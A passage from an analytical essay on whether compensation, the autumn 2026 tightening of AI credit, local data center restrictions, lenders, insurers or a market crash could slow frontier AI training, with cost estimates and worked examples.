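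The availability of replacement power matters more to plant closures than the sums governments paid. Germany kept its last reactors open a little longer when gas ran short, and its 2030 coal exit is in doubt because politicians worry about replacement power. A pause in AI training would not cause disruption comparable to a blackout, but a full shutdown of AI systems might.

Foreign competition is a bigger obstacle to pausing AI development than to closing power plants. Uniper argued that foreign plants would replace Dutch coal power and emit carbon of their own, but the court didn't think this made compensation necessary. AI services can reach customers almost anywhere, while electricity can cross borders only where there are enough power lines. A dangerous model trained abroad could also harm the country that had paused. A government could therefore pay $70 billion a year for a pause that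 adds very little safety.

Closing plants and compensating their owners can also be slow. Germany's nuclear exit took 21 years from the 2002 law to the last closure, and the utilities waited almost ten years after Fukushima for their settlement. Amodei has argued that even one or two extra years could matter for AI safety, and a slow negotiation over compensation could use up all of that time. Congress could instead write a payment formula into the law that creates the pause. The pause could then start immediately, and companies could show their lenders what they would receive.

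## How finance and local politics can slow AI themselves

Paying data center owners to pause training would cost a government $70 billion a year, by the rough estimate above. Lenders can slow the same owners at no cost to taxpayers by refusing to lend. Many AI companies now rely so heavily on outside funding that the financial exposure that might block a slowdown could also cause one. In autumn 2026, lenders pulled back for a few weeks. Meanwhile, state and local governments were restricting data centers for reasons that had little to do with AI safety.

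### The autumn 2026 credit tightening

Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening its lending. There were signs of strain by July, when Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had to offer extra interest to sell $25 billion of bonds.

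The computing company CoreWeave had the most trouble. Bonds it sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The average yield on low-rated bonds was 8.41% (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026), so investors were worried about CoreWeave in particular.

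Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 10% of the insured amount per year. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story, translates this into a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, a 10% yearly premium covers a default risk of about 17% a year, or 60% over five years. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also want a profit for taking on the risk.

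*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) links these events to worries about refinancing and to a high inflation figure that briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%. None of these events was a reaction to the dangers of AI. CoreWeave's chief executive told staff that the market was acting irrationally.

Several companies had to postpone stock listings. Firmus, a data center company backed by Nvidia, shelved one that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Financial Times report that SB Energy, majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, had put its listing on hold. SB Energy needs $174 billion to fulfill its contracts, mostly with OpenAI, and has not yet finished a data center.

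By December, the volume of borrowing had recovered, but its price had not. Companies issued $80 billion of AI-related debt between November 1 and 29, more than in any other month of the year except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). That brought the year's total to $599 billion, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. The Federal Reserve had already counted more than $680 billion by October, but the two totals cover different kinds of debt, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

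The safest data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of the year and nearly 7% in mid-November. Investment bank analysts warn that these bonds become much harder to sell as yields approach 8% (Blakeley, 2026, *The AI boom is running out of credit*). CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

### How borrowing costs reach a training run

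Higher interest rates mostly affect sites that companies haven't built yet. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays around 7% on about 96% of its existing debt, because customers with good credit ratings back that debt. Rike and Buchanan estimate that a developer with strong tenants can still borrow at 7% to 9%, while one with uncertain or unidentified customers pays about 15%.

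The owner of the illustrative one-gigawatt site described earlier puts in $15 billion, borrows $35 billion over six years and earns $12 billion a year after running costs.

| Interest rate | Debt payments per year | Cash left for the owner per year | Owner's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $7.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 21% |
| 10% | $8.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 15% |
| 15% | $9.2 billion | $2.8 billion | 3% |

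At 15%, the owner would earn more by buying government bonds, so it wouldn't build the site.

The lost site would affect AI labs only after a year or two, because they reserve data centers that far ahead. A loan that a developer failed to get in September 2026 would mean less computing power in 2027 or 2028. Even CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its August forecast was $35 billion to $39 billion, so the October panic hadn't reduced its plans for the year.

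Once the shortage arrived, a lab would have to choose between serving customers, running experiments and training its next model. Suppose its computing capacity would triple every year with easy credit but only double with tight credit. Tight credit would then increase the time it needs to reach ten times its current capacity from 25 months to 40.

The effect on AI progress would be smaller, because labs also find ways to do more with each chip. If better methods tripled what the lab could do with each chip every year, it would reach ten times its current effective capacity in 15.4 months instead of 12.6. In this example, a severe and lasting credit squeeze delays progress by less than three months. A squeeze that ended after a few weeks, like the one in autumn 2026, would cause almost no delay.

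### Why the hyperscalers are less affected

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can borrow at rates barely above the US government's. Amazon's extra interest in July was about 0.2 percentage points on its longest-dated bonds. Even on the whole $25 billion, that would have cost roughly $50 million a year, compared with capital expenditure of $78.7 billion in the third quarter alone.

The four hyperscalers also have more ways to raise money. Rike and Buchanan report that Alphabet announced an $85 billion share sale and Meta a $95 billion one. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure averaged about $70 billion a month in the third quarter, three times what all AI borrowers raised from lenders in September.

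Hyperscalers are becoming more dependent on lenders. The Federal Reserve says their strong cash flows reduced their need to borrow until this year. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) reports a forecast that their free cash flow will fall to minus $200 billion in 2027 before recovering. Insuring the debt of Alphabet, Meta or Amazon against default now costs at least twice as much as it did at the start of the year (中财网's *AI债务发行热潮颠覆信用市场避险规则* (2026)).

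A credit squeeze therefore slows the weakest borrowers first, and those aren't necessarily the companies developing the most dangerous AI. Labs that rent from small developers may run short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, has a $45 billion deal with the cloud company Nscale, which had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans to have almost 500,000. Google, by contrast, can keep training in data centers it owns.

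### Restrictions on data centers

Local governments began blocking data centers well before credit tightened. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year. That month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a $3.6 billion project after residents objected to its water use.

State governments followed. New York has imposed a temporary moratorium on large new projects, and Pennsylvania and Texas have introduced rules that could reduce construction, according to Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*. Legislators in dozens of other states have proposed restrictions. A 2025 Texas law already required very large new electricity users to pay more of the cost of connecting to the grid and to accept being cut off in an emergency.

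The best dollar figures for blocked investment are from 2025. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents helped block $18 billion of US projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Over the next three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. For 2026, Parekh cites a count by the regulatory data firm RegLayer, which found that at least 47 large projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked. More than 1,000 communities had tried to introduce moratoriums or other restrictions.

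These figures overstate the loss to AI. A delayed project may still open. The research firm Bernstein considers only about 35% of the planned US pipeline credible, so opponents have presumably stopped some data centers that nobody would have built anyway.

Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and the loss of land, and some object to noise. They have good reason to worry about bills. The independent monitor for PJM, a grid operator serving about 67 million people in the eastern United States, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one recent auction for backup generating capacity to data centers. That is about $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it.

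Local opposition can also make lenders nervous. In September, Oracle told the developer of its New Mexico data center that it couldn't make its payments on time because of permit delays and protests. It invoked *force majeure*, a contract clause that excuses a party when events beyond its control keep it from meeting its obligations. Kuttner (2026), in *The Coming AI Meltdown*, doubts that courts will accept this. The project has $18 billion of debt, so at 7% interest, each month of delay would cost about $105 million.

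### Why local bans don't predict a training pause

These restrictions are evidence that investors can lose political fights. New York adopted a moratorium despite the money at stake, and Texas tightened its rules even though it is one of the most attractive places to build. Mancur Olson's theory helps explain why, because here the residents are the small group with a lot to lose. A family next to a proposed data center has more reason to attend a council meeting than a distant index fund investor does.

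Investors may also have chosen not to fight very hard. They told Axios they expected much of the opposition to fade after the midterm elections, and that plenty of states would still welcome them. In Tucson, the developer kept its site under county rules and switched to a cooling system that needed much less water. A nationwide training pause would leave companies nowhere else to go, so they would have much more reason to resist it.

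Many of the restrictions are also negotiable. If a state asked the owner of the one-gigawatt site to pay $500 million a year toward the grid, the owner's yearly cash after debt payments would fall from $4 billion to $3.5 billion, and the site could still be worth building. But paying residents' bills would not reassure someone who fears that the next model will be uncontrollable.

Most importantly, none of these rules limits training, which a lab can continue in existing data centers or in another state. Someone who opposes a data center because of its water use might not object to a lab training the same model elsewhere.

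### Could lenders demand safety?

Lenders regularly attach conditions to loans. They could refuse to finance a data center unless the lab using it accepted outside safety tests or protected its models from theft. They have a financial reason to do so, because an accident that led to a full shutdown could cost the lenders behind the one-gigawatt site up to $35 billion, and they would get no share of the profit if taking more risk paid off.

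Banks have set conditions like these before. Since 2003, many have followed the Equator Principles, which require environmental and social reviews of large projects. Some lenders also charge less interest if the borrower meets environmental goals, but the discount is often less than a tenth of a percentage point. On a $35 billion loan, a discount that size would save less than $35 million a year, far too little to persuade a lab to delay a valuable model.

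An outright refusal to lend would be a much stronger threat, but it works only while money is scarce. By November, companies were raising large sums again, so a lab that disliked one lender's safety terms could probably have found another. Anthropic has cash from its share sale, so it has little need to accept lenders' terms.

Many lenders also have no contract with a lab. Their borrower may be a developer or a special-purpose vehicle that owns the buildings and has little information about the models inside. According to 中财网, investors are now looking more closely at whether projects will be finished, how well leases protect investors, and what they could seize in a default. Those terms protect repayment, and they could push a struggling lab to release models sooner to bring in money.

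### Could insurers demand safety?

Insurers have more experience judging accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when buying insurance makes companies safer. Insurance creates moral hazard, as an expected bailout does, but an insurer can also charge risky customers more, inspect them, pay for safety research or refuse to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the extra carelessness.

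Insurance helps most when something else is already making a company too careless. For AI labs, Trout's list of such causes includes competition for market share, overconfident founders, the prospect of a government bailout, and the fact that labs may be "judgment-proof," meaning that they couldn't pay for all the damage they might cause. A lab also has less commercial reason to prevent a disaster that mostly harms people who aren't its customers than an airline has to prevent crashes, which drive away passengers.

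Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure is worth $50 billion a year to society but only $5 billion a year to the lab, because the lab can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth.

A $100 billion insurance policy doesn't close much of that gap. If the insurer prices the risk correctly, the safety measure lowers the yearly premium by $500 million, which brings the measure's value to the lab to $5.5 billion. Buying much more coverage would be difficult because reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital worldwide. Anthropic has warned shareholders that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and this limited capital makes the warning believable.

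Insurance could help more if the lab underestimates the danger. If its leaders thought the yearly chance of disaster was only 0.01%, they would value the safety measure at $50 million. The insurer's $500 million discount is ten times as large, and the lab would get it whatever its leaders believed.

But the insurer has to estimate the risk better than the lab does. No one has data on past AI catastrophes, and Nolan reports that Anthropic expects it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Critics of regulation by insurance point out that insurers have sometimes underpriced coverage to win customers, or accepted superficial compliance.

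Trout doesn't expect effective insurance to emerge on its own, and proposes a law requiring the major developers to buy coverage for catastrophes, ideally from one specialized insurer that they own together. Because each lab would help pay for the others' accidents, it would have a reason to watch them. The law would bar labs from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.

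Nuclear power is the nearest precedent. US law requires the owner of a large reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance, and reactor owners share further costs up to a total of around $16 billion. The government had to create this system in 1957 because insurers wouldn't cover the full risk, and it limited the owners' liability. If Congress required similar insurance for frontier AI, insurers could block a model by refusing to cover it, much as a regulator could by refusing to license it. Without such a law, insurers can mostly protect only themselves, as some did when they asked to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies.

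### Would a crash lead to stricter rules?

A crash would probably cut AI investment more than any restriction adopted so far, but people disagree about what would happen to regulation afterward. Colgan and colleagues' theory of asset politics implies that AI companies would lose influence along with their wealth. Others think a crash would lead to rescues, leave a few very large companies in control and make politicians desperate for investment.

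The dot-com crash is a useful comparison because it also hit companies that had built too much infrastructure. The Federal Reserve compares AI construction with that era's telecommunications boom. After share prices fell, accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom came to light. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened auditing rules and made executives certify their companies' accounts. The Senate passed the final bill 99 to 0 and the House 423 to 3, so the crash and scandals had clearly weakened corporate opposition.

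By contrast, regulators loosened telecommunications rules. Phone companies had to lease parts of their networks to competitors, but in 2003 the Federal Communications Commission exempted most new fiber connections to homes, arguing that the requirement discouraged investment. By early 2006, two regional phone companies had bought the two largest long-distance carriers, AT&T and MCI (formerly WorldCom).

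The 2008 crash also had mixed effects. Congress tightened rules on banks in 2010, but large banks had grown by buying failing ones, as JPMorgan did with Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual. In 2012, with unemployment still above 8%, large majorities in both parties passed the JOBS Act, which loosened rules on how smaller companies raise money.

In both cases Congress mainly tightened rules on what people blamed for their financial losses. After an AI crash, it might therefore require companies to report leases and guarantees as debt, or limit how much insurers can lend to data centers. A limit on training would address a danger other than financial loss. People might take that danger less seriously after a crash, because many would conclude that AI had been overhyped.

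The industry also looks likely to consolidate. The research firm Gartner, cited by Mills, predicts that more than 80% of specialized AI cloud companies will stop operating independently by 2030. Governments might find it easier to agree on pacing with fewer companies to persuade, but the remaining companies would probably be the hyperscalers, which need outside money least.

A crash could also make training cheaper for the companies that survive it. Suppose a buyer purchases the $50 billion site out of bankruptcy for $20 billion, with six years of chip life left. To earn a 10% return, the buyer needs about $6.6 billion of income a year, compared with $13.5 billion for the original owner. It could rent out the same computing for roughly half the price, and a lab with cash could use that computing to train a larger model.
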